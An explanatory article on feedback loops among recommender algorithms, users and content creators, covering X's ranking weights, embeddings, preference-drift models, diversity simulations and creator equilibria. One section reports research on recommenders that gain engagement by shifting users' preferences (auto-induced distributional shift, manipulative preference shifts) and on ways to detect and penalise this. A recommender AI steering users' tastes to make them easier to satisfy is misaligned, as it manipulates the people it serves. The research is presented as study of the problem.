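# Feedback between recommenders, content creators and users, and why it is hard to reason about

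## The parts of a recommendation platform and how they are joined

A recommendation platform is an online service on which an algorithm chooses what each person sees. YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and X work this way, as do many shops and music services. Users consume content, and creators (people, firms or programs) supply it and gain when others see it. The recommender, usually several models run in sequence, picks a handful of items for each user from a stock too large for anyone to look through. It learns from what users do, users change in response to what they see, and creators change what they make in order to be seen.

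When a user of X (formerly Twitter) gets angry at a political post and replies, the recommender counts the reply as engagement, meaning the clicks, likes, watch time and other behaviour that platforms record and use as a training signal. That record may not distinguish a hostile reply from a friendly one. The user's next feed then holds more posts of the same kind, and some of those draw angry replies too. People who write posts also notice which ones spread, and some write similar posts next. Mint's *Not impressed with a political post on X?* reports that Ziv Epstein, a Stanford researcher who helped to study the feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024, described the part of this process between user and algorithm as a feedback loop that encourages outrage.

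### From a stock of posts to a feed

X is a convenient example of a recommendation platform because it has published much of its recommender's code, in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Other large platforms follow roughly the same steps, which Brookings describes in *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?*, an explainer from the early 2020s.

The first step is retrieval, in which the recommender selects candidate posts, because scoring every post for every user would take too long and cost too much. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes this step in the 2025 version of X's code. When a user opens the "For You" timeline, the recommender gathers about 1,700 candidates. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from about 35 other sources that look for posts by strangers that fit the user's interests.

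A heavier model then scores each candidate by predicting what the user would do with it. In the notes to its code, X (2026) describes a model that estimates fifteen probabilities, including the chance that the user will like the post, reply to it, repost it, follow its author, block its author or report it. The score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, with negative weights for blocks and reports.

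The weights matter a good deal. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives three from the 2023 release: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a pleasant post has a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a retweet and 1% of a reply. Its score is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.205. A provocative post with a 2% chance of a like, 1% of a retweet and 5% of a reply scores 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.675 = 0.695, more than three times as much. Li and Gao note that the reply weight is down to 5.0 in the weights X published in August 2026. If the other two weights are unchanged, the scores become 0.12 and 0.27, so the provocative post still scores higher, but by less.

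Ranking puts the candidates in order of score and keeps the top ones, with some corrections. X's current model scores each post without reference to the other candidates, so a separate rule has to lower the scores of an author who appears repeatedly. Other corrections simply multiply the score. In the 2025 code, the default factor is 0.75 for posts from accounts the user does not follow and another 0.75 for replies, so a stranger's reply keeps about 56% of its score, unless X sets other values in production. Ranking also magnifies differences, and would do so even if every prediction were perfect. People look mostly at the top of a list, so a small gap in score can become a large gap in visibility, as De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca point out in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026).

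The last step is retraining. The platform logs whether users scroll, like, reply or move on, and engineers retrain the models on the new logs because a recommender gets steadily worse without fresh data. But the logs cover only what the recommender showed. A user who never clicked on gardening videos may dislike gardening, or may never have seen one. De Pasquale and colleagues call this problem exposure bias.

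### Embeddings and scores

How does a machine find posts that "fit the user's interests" among millions? The usual answer is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a user or an item. The training process adjusts the lists until a user's numbers and an item's numbers, combined in a simple way, predict engagement. That combination is the inner product: multiply the matching entries and add. If p is the list for user u and q the list for item i, the score is

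s(u, i) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ

Two dimensions are enough to show how this works. De Pasquale and colleagues picture films on one axis from horror to romance and another from comedy to drama. Suppose romance and drama are positive, and a user, Alice, has the (again invented) numbers (0.9, 0.6). *Titanic*, at (0.8, 0.9), scores 0.72 + 0.54 = 1.26. *Scary Movie*, a horror spoof at (−0.7, −0.8), scores −0.63 − 0.48 = −1.11. The platform will put *Titanic* near the top of Alice's list and will probably never show her the spoof.

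Suppose she comes across *Scary Movie* anyway and watches it to the end. A simple learning rule might add a tenth of the film's numbers to hers, moving her to (0.83, 0.52). Her score for *Titanic* falls to 1.13, and her score for *Scary Movie* rises to −1.00. One evening changes little, but a hundred similar evenings would move her to another part of the map, and the recommender would then choose from the films near her new position.

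Real embeddings have more dimensions. Matrix factorisation, the classic method, typically uses between 20 and 100, and the small demonstration model in X's 2026 release uses 256. Nobody labels the axes; training finds whatever directions help the model predict. For retrieval, X now uses a "two-tower" design, which has become standard. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the system fetches the posts whose lists have the largest inner products with the user's.

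### Three systems and the wiring between them

So far only the recommender has had any inner workings. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, give users and creators the same treatment. They describe each participant as a dynamical system, meaning something that changes over time by a rule, and they need three ingredients for it. The state x is whatever the participant carries from one moment to the next. An update rule f produces the next state, and an output rule g produces what the others can observe:

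x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

y(t) = g(x(t), u(t), w(t))

The time step is t, u is the input from the other participants (in the score above, u was a user), and w is everything else, such as chance or outside events. The recommender, users and creators each have their own x, f and g.

| Part | State x | Input u | Output y | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender | Its estimates of users and items | Users' behaviour, creators' uploads | Recommendations | Engagement |
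| User | Preferences, attention, willingness to stay | Recommendations | Clicks, watch time, ratings | Content worth the time |
| Creator | Decisions about what to make and whether to stay | Exposure and engagement received | Uploaded content | Exposure or engagement, less the cost of production |

A coupled system consists of several such systems, where the output of one is an input to another. At each step, the user sees the recommender's output, and the user's response becomes an input to the recommender at the next step. Dean and colleagues also require the recommendations to change the people's state. In the film example, the recommender revised what it inferred about Alice, but Alice herself didn't have to change. That example is a loop because her clicks alter what she sees next, but it doesn't meet their definition. A model in which *Scary Movie* gives her a taste for spoofs would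 meet it.

Their smallest example has one user and a stream of videos. The state is the user's attention span, the input is the quality q of the video on offer, and the output is watch time. Half of the attention span drains away at each step, and the quality of the video tops it up:

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + q(t)

watch time y(t) = q(t)·x(t)

The table shows four steps of this, starting from an attention span of 1, first with videos of constant quality and then with a single bad video at step 1. The units are arbitrary.

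| Step | Quality, steady run | Attention | Watch time | Quality, run with a dud | Attention | Watch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.875 | 1.875 | 1 | 1.475 | 1.475 |

In the steady run, attention climbs towards 2 and stays there. The dud reduces watch time both at step 1 and afterwards. At step 2 the video has quality 1 in both runs, but the user watches for 1.75 in the steady run and 0.95 in the run with the dud. The recommender's log contains watch times but not attention span, so a model that treats attention as fixed would underrate the video at step 2, even though the dud before it caused the shorter watch time.

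Dean and colleagues do not specify the recommender's rule in this example. Suppose the platform saves its better videos for people who watch a lot, and sets the next video's quality at half the last watch time, so q(t+1) = 0.5·y(t). Suppose also that the user's attention span starts at 2. If the first video has quality 1, watch time is 2, the next video again has quality 1, and nothing changes. If the first video has quality 1.1, watch time goes 2.2, 2.31, 2.48, 2.77 and keeps rising. If it has quality 0.9, watch time goes 1.8, 1.71, 1.58, 1.41 and falls towards zero. This is a toy model, since no real attention span grows without limit. The user follows the same rule as in the table, where attention always settled at twice the quality when quality was held steady, whatever the starting point.

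### Feedback, trajectory, equilibrium

Each of those runs is a trajectory, the sequence of states that the whole system passes through over time. Feedback means that a part's output returns to it as an input through the other parts. Negative feedback shrinks a departure from some resting level. The user's rule does this when quality is steady, halving the distance from the resting level at every step. Positive feedback enlarges the departure. With the recommender's rule added, the gap between watch time and its resting value of 2 grew by roughly half at each step, with watch time rising in one run and falling in the other.

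A positive feedback loop can be harmful. In one that De Pasquale and colleagues describe, the model makes poor predictions for a group of users. Those users get worse recommendations, so they engage less and produce less data, and the model's predictions for them stay poor.

A fixed point is a state that the updates leave unchanged, such as an attention span of 2 with videos of quality 1. An equilibrium, a related idea from game theory, is a state in which no participant gains by changing its own behaviour alone. Most models of creators are used to find equilibria. If each creator's update rule is to make whatever benefits it most given what the others are making, an equilibrium is also a fixed point. A system may have a fixed point without reaching it or staying near it. In the toy example, making the first video one tenth better or worse sent the system permanently away from the fixed point.

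### What each part is after

The recommender's models are built only to predict behaviour accurately. The platform sets the weights that decide which behaviour counts, and it profits when engagement rises. It can change that decision at short notice. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports that X has announced a ranking model that better predicts how long a person will look at a post and a retrieval model that looks for posts people read to the end. After such a change, creators and users face a different recommender even though their own behaviour hasn't changed.

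Creators want to be seen, or to be paid for being seen, and making things takes effort, so they have reason to study the recommender. Some read its code line by line. Bekavac and Mayer found that most commentary on X's 2025 code came from bloggers and practitioners trying to reverse-engineer it or gain more reach. In a later thread, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick told other posters that posts written to attract replies might now lose the points for those replies, though he could not confirm that the rule was live.

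Users' aims are the hardest to specify. In many models, users have no aim, only preferences that drift towards or away from what they see. In others, users engage with what they agree with. De Pasquale and colleagues use that assumption in their own example but concede that it simplifies, since people also engage with things that offend or enrage them. Much of the time the aims of the platform, creator and user overlap, as when a good film suits all three. They diverge when a user posts an angry reply, because the platform gets engagement and the creator gets reach, while the user gets an argument that he or she may not have wanted.

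One question this arrangement raises is whether the joined system settles over time, where it settles, and who is better off once it has. Dean and colleagues reviewed the field in April 2024 and found that models of users and models of creators were largely separate. Two years later, De Pasquale and colleagues drew all three parts in one diagram but still treated the user-side and creator-side loops one at a time.

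Inspecting the parts of a platform is not enough to work out how the whole behaves. One reason is limited access. Bekavac and Mayer list 13 places where X's running code depends on a model, a label list or a setting that the 2025 release leaves out. Another is size. As Brookings argues, nobody can work out how a model with trillions of parameters behaves by reading the parameters. Even with full access and a small model, the code would not contain the rules by which users and creators change their behavior.

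## How recommendations and users change each other

A platform's logs record what users did, but not the rule by which users change, so researchers have to propose a rule and work out what follows from it. Each model in this section includes such a rule for users and assumes that creators make nothing in response to the feed.

Suppose Alice, the film viewer from the last section, watches *Scary Movie* to the end, and a week later her home page is full of horror spoofs. The recommender's estimate of her taste may have narrowed while her taste stayed the same. She would still enjoy a romance, but the page no longer shows any, which is exposure bias again. Or her taste may have changed. Perhaps she had never seen a spoof before, liked this one, and now wants more. Or she may have left the film running strategically, because she was sick of romances and hoped to see fewer.

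The log looks the same in all three cases, but the right response differs. If only the estimate has narrowed, putting a few romances back on the page will correct it, because Alice will click on them. If her taste has shifted, she will scroll past them. If she is trying to train the algorithm, putting them back will undo her work.

Popular terms don't distinguish between these cases. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, found that almost every study defines those phrases differently, which makes results hard to compare. They suggest measuring three things separately: what users engage with, what the platform shows them and what they think. Most of the theory concerns how the content a platform shows affects what users think.

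### Models of drifting taste

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, start with one user and one item. The user's interest in the item is a number μ, positive for liking and negative for dislike, and it changes a little each time the item appears. They call the interest degenerate if it moves without limit away from its starting point. In the simplest version, the rule is

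μ(t+1) = (1 + k)·μ(t) + b

If k lies between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. The attention span in the last section's toy example followed this rule with k = −0.5 and b = 1, so it settled at 2. If k is positive, interest grows exponentially in either direction. With k = 0.1 and b = 0, a user who starts at 1 reaches 2.6 after ten exposures and 117 after fifty, and a user who starts at −1 reaches −117 after fifty.

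Adding chance to the rule doesn't necessarily stop this. Suppose that no step exceeds some maximum size, that interest above a certain level rises on average by at least a fixed amount per exposure, and that interest below a certain level falls on average by at least a fixed amount. Jiang and colleagues prove that interest then goes to plus or minus infinity with probability 1, as long as chance can carry it out of the middle range. They also prove a weaker result under very mild conditions, in which interest eventually passes every bound but may come back. Only the stronger result describes anything like an echo chamber. For example, a user who tires of an item slightly whenever she clicks on it and warms to it slightly whenever she passes it over meets the weaker result's conditions, even though her interest keeps returning to the middle, because an unusually long run of passing it over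 will eventually carry her interest beyond any bound.

The drift comes from the assumption that interest in an item leads a user to click on it, and that the click raises their interest. The theorems require only that the user keeps seeing the item, so even a recommender that picks at random will eventually produce the drift.

The recommender does affect how fast a user's interests change. Jiang and colleagues simulated a catalogue of 100 items, with five shown at each of 5,000 steps. Interests changed fastest under a recommender that had advance information on how strongly the user's interest in each item would grow. The second fastest was under one that had the user's exact current interests, followed by two standard learning algorithms (Thompson sampling and UCB) that try out items they have little data on, and then random choice. Under every recommender except random choice, both the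 feed and the user's top interests soon narrowed to about five items.

A little noise in the well-informed recommender's scores sped up the drift in the user's interests, because the recommender then found items that the user came to like faster than its earlier picks. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift. Adding new items slowed it under every recommender. If the catalogue grew fast enough, the drift stopped under random choice and the two learning algorithms, but the two recommenders with perfect knowledge still drove interests to extremes at every growth rate simulated.

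In this model, a user who warms to one horror spoof is no likelier to enjoy another. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that this leaves out the basis of matrix factorisation, where one watch changes the scores of all similar items. Their recommender keeps an embedding for the user, picks items with a probability that rises with the score s, and converts the score into a predicted chance of a like, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The user's true chance of liking the item is

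σ(s) + γ·α(s)·r(s), with r(s) = 2.33·s·e^(−s²)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, measures how suggestible the user is, and α(s) is a scaling factor that keeps the result between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5 and a score of 0.7, the recommender predicts a like 67% of the time, but the user likes the item 83% of the time. The recommender learns from the extra likes and raises the score. At a score of 1.4, it predicts 80% and the true rate is 85%, so the gap is smaller, though it never closes.

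They prove from this rule that if the items vary along every dimension of the embedding, the only fixed point is a user with no preferences. From any other starting point, the user's embedding grows longer with each average update. If the items' features are also uncorrelated, every score moves further from zero, so the user's likes and dislikes both grow stronger. They leave open how quickly this happens.

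The crucial assumption is that the user's true preference is, by definition, a bit more extreme than the recommender's estimate, whatever that estimate is. If the recommender overestimates Alice's fondness for horror, she becomes fonder of horror. This definition excludes people with firm tastes, who would correct the recommender when it overshot.

Kalimeris and colleagues (2021) also report an experiment on Facebook's video recommender, with 37,000 treated users and 37,000 controls. If videos with borderline nudity averaged more than 25% of what a treated user saw in a week, the platform multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for that user. Over three weeks, the treated group saw progressively fewer of them, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This fits the theory that the recommender had amplified a preference. It fits equally well with the possibility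 that the recommender's estimate of users' preferences had narrowed too far, and that they never wanted so many of these videos. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it only measured what users saw and did.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use a rule from research on opinions. Under biased assimilation, people move towards content that they already agree with and away from content that they don't. The user's preferences p and the item q are both lists of numbers with length 1, so only their directions count. After each recommendation the preferences become

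p + η·(p·q)·q

and the model then rescales them to length 1. The inner product p·q is the user's affinity for the item, and η sets the size of the step. If the affinity is positive, the user moves towards the item; if it is negative, the user moves away. When the recommender shows one item over and over, the tangent of the angle between the user and the item (or its exact opposite, for a user who dislikes it) shrinks by a factor of 1 + η each time. The table follows two users who start out almost indifferent, with η = 0.1.

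| Times shown | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affinity of a user slightly in favour | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.996 |
| Affinity of a user slightly against | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.56 | −0.87 | −0.996 |

The two end up at opposite poles after seeing the same thing. This polarisation doesn't require personalisation, and earlier authors had already found it in models of mass media. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, modelled networks in which people mostly listen to others like themselves, and found that these networks polarise only if people also assimilate information in this biased way. So with creators fixed, the polarisation in these models comes from how people react to content. The result could change if people reacted differently. For example, Dean and Morgenstern mention evidence that people get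 bored with content that is too similar, which is negative feedback.

If the recommender's reward is affinity, biased assimilation makes its task almost trivial. It can pick any item the user likes even slightly and show it forever, and its total shortfall from a perfect score stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. Dean and Morgenstern therefore look for recommendations that leave users' preferences roughly where they started. If the platform knows the user's preferences and the catalogue is varied enough, it can mix items whose effects on those preferences cancel out. The shortfall, now measured by distance from the user's initial preferences, then grows only logarithmically with time. They also give conditions under which the platform can infer those initial preferences from the user's reactions, even though each recommendation it makes to learn them also changes the user's preferences.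 *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) extends this line of analysis to several users.

### How a recommender can gain by changing users

If a recommender shows a user the same item forever and earns ever higher ratings for it, the user has become easier to predict, but the recommender has not become better at predicting people. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for cases like this, in which an algorithm's behaviour changes the data it later receives. Users' interests may change, or the user base itself may change, as when inflammatory content drives moderates away and leaves a more predictable audience.

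This can happen even if nobody intends it and the algorithm doesn't plan ahead. Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present whenever some behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the model would not learn that behaviour in training. Ordinary training often hides the incentive to change users, because it adjusts the model to reduce today's errors without accounting for how today's output affects tomorrow's users. A small change to the training process can reveal the incentive, so that the model learns to change users.

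Krueger and colleagues show this with a simple test. A program has to predict two random numbers, each of which averages zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if its guess for one of them is above 0.5, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step, so a bad guess now makes the task easier later. Under ordinary training, the program learned to guess zero. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs several copies of the program side by side, periodically overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies their settings. With the outer loop, the programs often learned to guess above 0.5, although the measure of success had not changed. The copies that did so had an easier task by the time the outer loop compared them, so it kept them.

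The same paper simulates a news recommender. With the outer loop, users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further, and the user base changed more for the same accuracy. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the copies through separate environments, so that no copy would benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated news feed. A company that runs several versions of its recommender for a month and keeps the one with the highest engagement at the end is also running a kind of outer loop, though Krueger and colleagues did not study that case.

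In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues study recommenders trained with reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a long series of recommendations. Such a recommender can raise engagement by moving users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. They simulated users whose preferences respond to what they see, and used logs of the users' behaviour to train a model that predicts how preferences would shift under a recommender not yet deployed. They then compared the predicted path with a "safe" one, such as the path preferences would take without interference from the system. In these simulations, a recommender penalised for leaving the safe path avoided the manipulative shifts and still produced engagement. Someone has to decide what counts as safe, however, and it is hard to know how tastes would have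 developed without recommendations on a platform where every user already sees them.

These results all come from simulations. Krueger and colleagues stress that users in their environment shift "by construction", so their experiments show what a training process will do if users are this malleable, but don't measure how malleable people are.

Stray and colleagues reviewed evidence on that question in 2023, and that evidence is fairly weak. Bots that watch partisan videos tend to be recommended more of them. Political advertising and cable news change opinions a little. People lean towards content they agree with, but strong partisans seem to read the other side more than moderates do, which the models of drift would not predict. The only study of the whole feedback loop that the reviewers knew of was itself a simulation. Audits of real users' exposure also have limits, and exposure alone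 doesn't reveal what users think.

This doesn't prove the sceptics right, because average effects could be small even if a few people change a great deal, or if change builds up over years. Stray and colleagues also expect any real loop to level off eventually, since people have limited time and hear from friends and family as well. How far a person would move before then is unknown, and it matters more than whether some mathematical quantity goes to infinity.

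### Users who train the recommender

All the models so far treat a click or a like as a noisy sign of interest. But many users know that the platform tracks their behavior, and some of them adjust what they click and like because of it.

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas, Madry and colleagues tested whether people use a recommender differently depending on how they think it works. Participants in a lab experiment listened to songs on a custom-built music player. The researchers told some participants that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes, and told others that it relied mainly on how long they listened. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second.

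The researchers also varied what participants stood to gain from shaping later recommendations. From the pattern of responses, they conclude that participants were not mainly doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they also try to shape their recommendations on real platforms. Some said they ignore content they like so that the platform won't flood them with it.

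The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to real platforms, where users have to guess how the algorithm works and may guess wrong. But even a modest effect is a problem for the models above. When a user skips a song she likes, the recommender lowers its estimate of her interest, although her interest hasn't changed. The meaning of a like also depends on what users believe about the algorithm. If a platform announces that it now gives replies less weight, as X did in its published code, its logs may change even if users' tastes don't.

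### From one user to a population

A recommender trains on everyone's data together, so one person's choices affect what others see. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018), an early simulation study, showed that training a recommender on behaviour influenced by earlier recommendations can make users more alike without making them any better off.

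More recent simulations start from real data and retrain the recommender regularly. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) uses the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. On each simulated day, the customers buy as many items as they actually bought that day. The adoption rate is the probability that a purchase comes from the recommender's list of 20 items. Otherwise, the customer chooses alone from a mixture of popular items, personal favourites and unfamiliar ones. The recommender retrains at the end of every month for 24 months. The paper tests seven recommenders, with adoption rates from 0 to 1. The customers change as their purchase histories grow, which affects both the recommender and their own later choices. Their tastes don't drift, unlike those of the users in Dean and Morgenstern's model.

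The Gini coefficient, used here to measure diversity, is 0 when all items have equal shares and approaches 1 when one item takes nearly everything, so a lower coefficient means more diversity. At full adoption, the average coefficient for an individual's purchases was between 11% and 35% lower than with no recommendations. Under most of the recommenders, though, the coefficient for all purchases together rose, by as much as 28%.

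A recommender can make every customer's shopping more diverse while making the market as a whole less diverse. For example, three customers might each make four purchases. Each has a different favourite item, and all of them buy some coffee. The recommender then persuades each of them to replace one purchase of their favourite with another coffee.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 novels, 1 coffee | 2 novels, 2 coffees |
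| Ben | 3 paints, 1 coffee | 2 paints, 2 coffees |
| Cleo | 3 seeds, 1 coffee | 2 seeds, 2 coffees |
| Individual Gini coefficient | 0.25 | 0 |
| Total sales | 3 of each item | 6 coffees, 2 of each other item |
| Collective Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.25 |

Each person now splits their purchases evenly, and coffee has half the market. Researchers call this the diversity paradox. The example also shows a weakness in the individual measure, which covers only items that a person has bought at least once. Nobody in the table tried anything new, but the coefficient still fell because they spread their purchases more evenly over the same two items.

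Whether users become more alike depends on the recommender. In the 2025 simulation, Barlacchi and colleagues measured similarity by the share of items two customers have in common. Similarity rose by up to 110% under LightGCN, which uses the network of who bought what. At full adoption, LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular items. Under NeuMF, a neural version of matrix factorisation and the most accurate of the seven recommenders, similarity fell by up to 33%. Individual diversity hardly changed under either recommender for the customers who bought least.

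A follow-up paper, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), adds listening data from the music service Last.fm and examines how the results develop over time. The simulation again lasts 24 months with monthly retraining, this time with eight recommenders and adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. On Amazon, concentration rose under most recommenders, and in the most extreme case the collective coefficient went from 0.71 without recommendations to 0.95 at full adoption. With that recommender, raising the adoption rate from 0.2 to 0.8 increased purchases of coffee by 36% and reduced purchases of electrical outlets by 86%. Similarity between customers more than doubled under three of the recommenders. On Last.fm, where the catalogue is larger and users overlap less, similarity rose by at most about 15% and concentration changed little.

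At any fixed adoption rate, individual diversity fell over the months of the simulation, on both the Last.fm and Amazon datasets and under every recommender. A higher adoption rate gave users a more diverse starting point but did not stop the decline. At the end of the simulation, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates still had clearly more diverse listening, while the difference on Amazon was small. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is illusory.

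That may be too strong. On Last.fm, the users who relied on recommendations most were still the more diverse ones after two years. The decline was also similar at all adoption rates, including zero, where nobody follows a recommendation. So the recommender can't be the only cause, and the simulated users' habit of going back to old favourites is probably another. Some of the decline may be arithmetic. A short purchase history contains mostly single purchases, which look even, and a person with stable habits will look less even as they buy their favourites again.

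Concentration levelled off in both simulated markets, as did similarity on Amazon, but the interests of Jiang and colleagues' single user grew without limit. The catalogue stayed the same throughout, but a real seller of electrical outlets who lost 86% of purchases would presumably change the product, advertise or give up.

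## What creators produce when an algorithm allocates attention

Unlike the models in the last section, which kept creators fixed, models of creators keep users' tastes fixed and let creators decide what to make based on who will see it.

### Two creators and two audiences

Suppose a platform has 100 users. Some want sports videos, the rest want travel videos, and nobody watches both. Two creators each make one kind of video, and if they make the same kind, the recommender splits the audience for that kind equally between them. The table shows how many users each creator gets.

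| What the creators make | 60 sports fans, 40 travel fans | 70 sports fans, 30 travel fans |
|---|---|---|
| Both make sports | 30 and 30 | 35 and 35 |
| One makes sports, one makes travel | 60 and 40 | 70 and 30 |
| Both make travel | 20 and 20 | 15 and 15 |

Suppose there are 60 sports fans and 40 travel fans, and two creators who split the fans evenly if they cover the same topic. If both make sports content, each has 30 users, and either can get 40 by switching to travel. Once one has switched, neither gains by moving, and everyone has something to watch. With 70 sports fans and 30 travel fans, the only travel creator has 30 users and can get 35 by switching to sports. Both creators end up making sports content, and the travel fans have nothing to watch.

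The tipping point is easy to find. If m is the majority's share of users, a creator who shares the majority gets m/2, and one who leaves for the minority gets 1 − m. Both creators stay with the majority if

m/2 ≥ 1 − m, which means m ≥ 2/3

With a 70/30 split between sports and travel fans, a sports creator who moved to travel would end up with 5 fewer users. The other creator would gain 35 users and 30 travel fans would have something to watch, but the creator who moved would get none of that benefit.

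Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024), in *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, prove a version of this for any number of creators and groups. If n_f creators serve group f, which has m_f users, the arrangement is an equilibrium exactly when

n_f / m_f ≤ (n_g + 1) / m_g for every pair of groups f and g

In words, no creator could gain users by switching to another group. With n creators and two groups, all the creators serve the majority only if it makes up at least n/(n + 1) of users, which is about 91% for ten creators. If 70% of users prefer sports and 30% prefer travel, seven of the ten creators would make sports content and three would make travel content.

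So extra creators protect a minority whose members all want the same thing, but do much less for a fragmented one. Suppose there are ten creators, 50 sports fans, and ten groups of 5 users, each with its own hobby. If all ten creators make sports content, each gets 5 users, and none would gain by switching to a hobby. The only other equilibrium has nine creators making sports content and one serving a single hobby. In both cases, at least 45 of the 50 hobbyists, who are half of all users, get nothing they want.

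### Exposure games

Most content is a mixture, and a travel video can have some sport in it. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, therefore let creators choose any point in the recommender's embedding space. In their exposure game, users and the trained recommender stay fixed. Each creator i picks an embedding s_i of length 1, so that nobody can win simply by inflating the numbers. The chance that a user with embedding c sees creator i's item is

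p_i(c) = e^(c·s_i/τ) / [e^(c·s_1/τ) + … + e^(c·s_n/τ)]

Each creator tries to maximize this chance, averaged over all users. The formula is called the softmax rule, and Hron and colleagues note that YouTube has used it directly.

The temperature τ controls how strongly the recommender favours the best match. Suppose two items score 0.9 and 0.6 with a user. The user sees the better match 95% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, 57% of the time at 1, and barely more than half the time at 10. At zero, the user always sees the better match. A higher temperature represents more exploration, in which the recommender shows items other than its first choice, partly to learn about them.

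A pure equilibrium, in which each creator settles on one thing to make, may not exist. One example has two creators and three users spaced evenly around a circle, with the temperature at zero, so each user sees the closer creator. Wherever one creator stands, the other can find a place closer to two of the three users. If the first stands where one user is, for instance, the second can stand midway between the other two users. The creators can't both have two users, so at least one of them always has a reason to move.

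Hron and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium may not exist at positive temperatures either. A mixed equilibrium, in which creators choose what to make at random with fixed probabilities, always exists. One can picture such a creator as dividing her time between several kinds of video.

At high temperatures, something close to a pure equilibrium returns, and in it everyone makes the same thing. When τ is large, the softmax rule is roughly

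p_i(c) ≈ 1/n + (creator i's score − average score of all n creators) / (n·τ)

At high temperatures, an extra point of score gains a creator the same exposure with every user, however well other creators already serve that user, so creators do best by aiming at the average user. At low temperatures, extra score matters most with users split almost evenly between two creators. Creators then settle near a cluster of users and shift slightly towards those a rival might take, which Hron and colleagues call protective positioning.

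This means exploration can reduce variety. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, recommenders that tried unfamiliar items slowed the drift in a user's interests, but in an exposure game, a recommender that explores heavily makes it harder for a niche creator to reach her niche, so she has less reason to serve it. The formula also divides the reward for aiming at the average user by the temperature τ, though, so at high temperatures a creator who ignores the average user loses very little. A small extra cost or a personal preference could easily outweigh the incentive.

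Hron and colleagues tested the prediction on embeddings trained from real ratings, for 943 users of the film site MovieLens and 13,698 users of the music service Last.fm. They simulated 10 or 100 creators who adjusted their content in small steps until they stopped improving. At a temperature of 1, the creators gathered at a single point on both datasets, regardless of the number of creators or the embedding size. At temperatures of 0.1 and 0.01, they formed more clusters.

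Men make up 71% of the MovieLens users, and the simulated creators skewed their content towards men more with 50-dimensional embeddings than with three-dimensional ones, presumably because the extra dimensions let them target users more precisely. On Last.fm, the larger embedding favoured content typical of male artists, who also outnumber women in that data. These measures use the recommender's predicted ratings, so they show whom the creators would target, which may differ from what men and women would enjoy.

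### When quality costs money

In an exposure game every item costs the same to make. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, let creators pay for quality. A creator picks a list of non-negative numbers whose direction is the genre and whose length is the quality. Each user sees the item with the largest inner product, and

profit = number of users won − quality^β

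The exponent β, which is at least 1, determines how fast costs rise with quality. Doubling quality doubles the cost if β = 1 and multiplies it by eight if β = 3.

This game never has a pure equilibrium. If two creators tie for a user, either can win that user with a tiny improvement. If nobody ties, a winning creator can cut quality slightly and keep the same audience. So in equilibrium, creators have to randomise. With two creators and one user, the equilibrium chance that a rival's quality falls below q is q^β. Producing quality q also costs q^β, so every quality between 0 and 1 earns zero profit on average.

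With more than one kind of user, creators also have to decide whether to specialise. Suppose there are two users, one who cares only about sport and another only about travel. Two specialised videos of quality 1 cost 1 each, or 2 in total. A single video that is just as good for both users is the list (1, 1), which has length √2 and therefore costs (√2)^β, or 2^(β/2). When β is below 2, this is less than the cost of two specialised videos, and every creator makes the same blend. When β is above 2, creators specialise.

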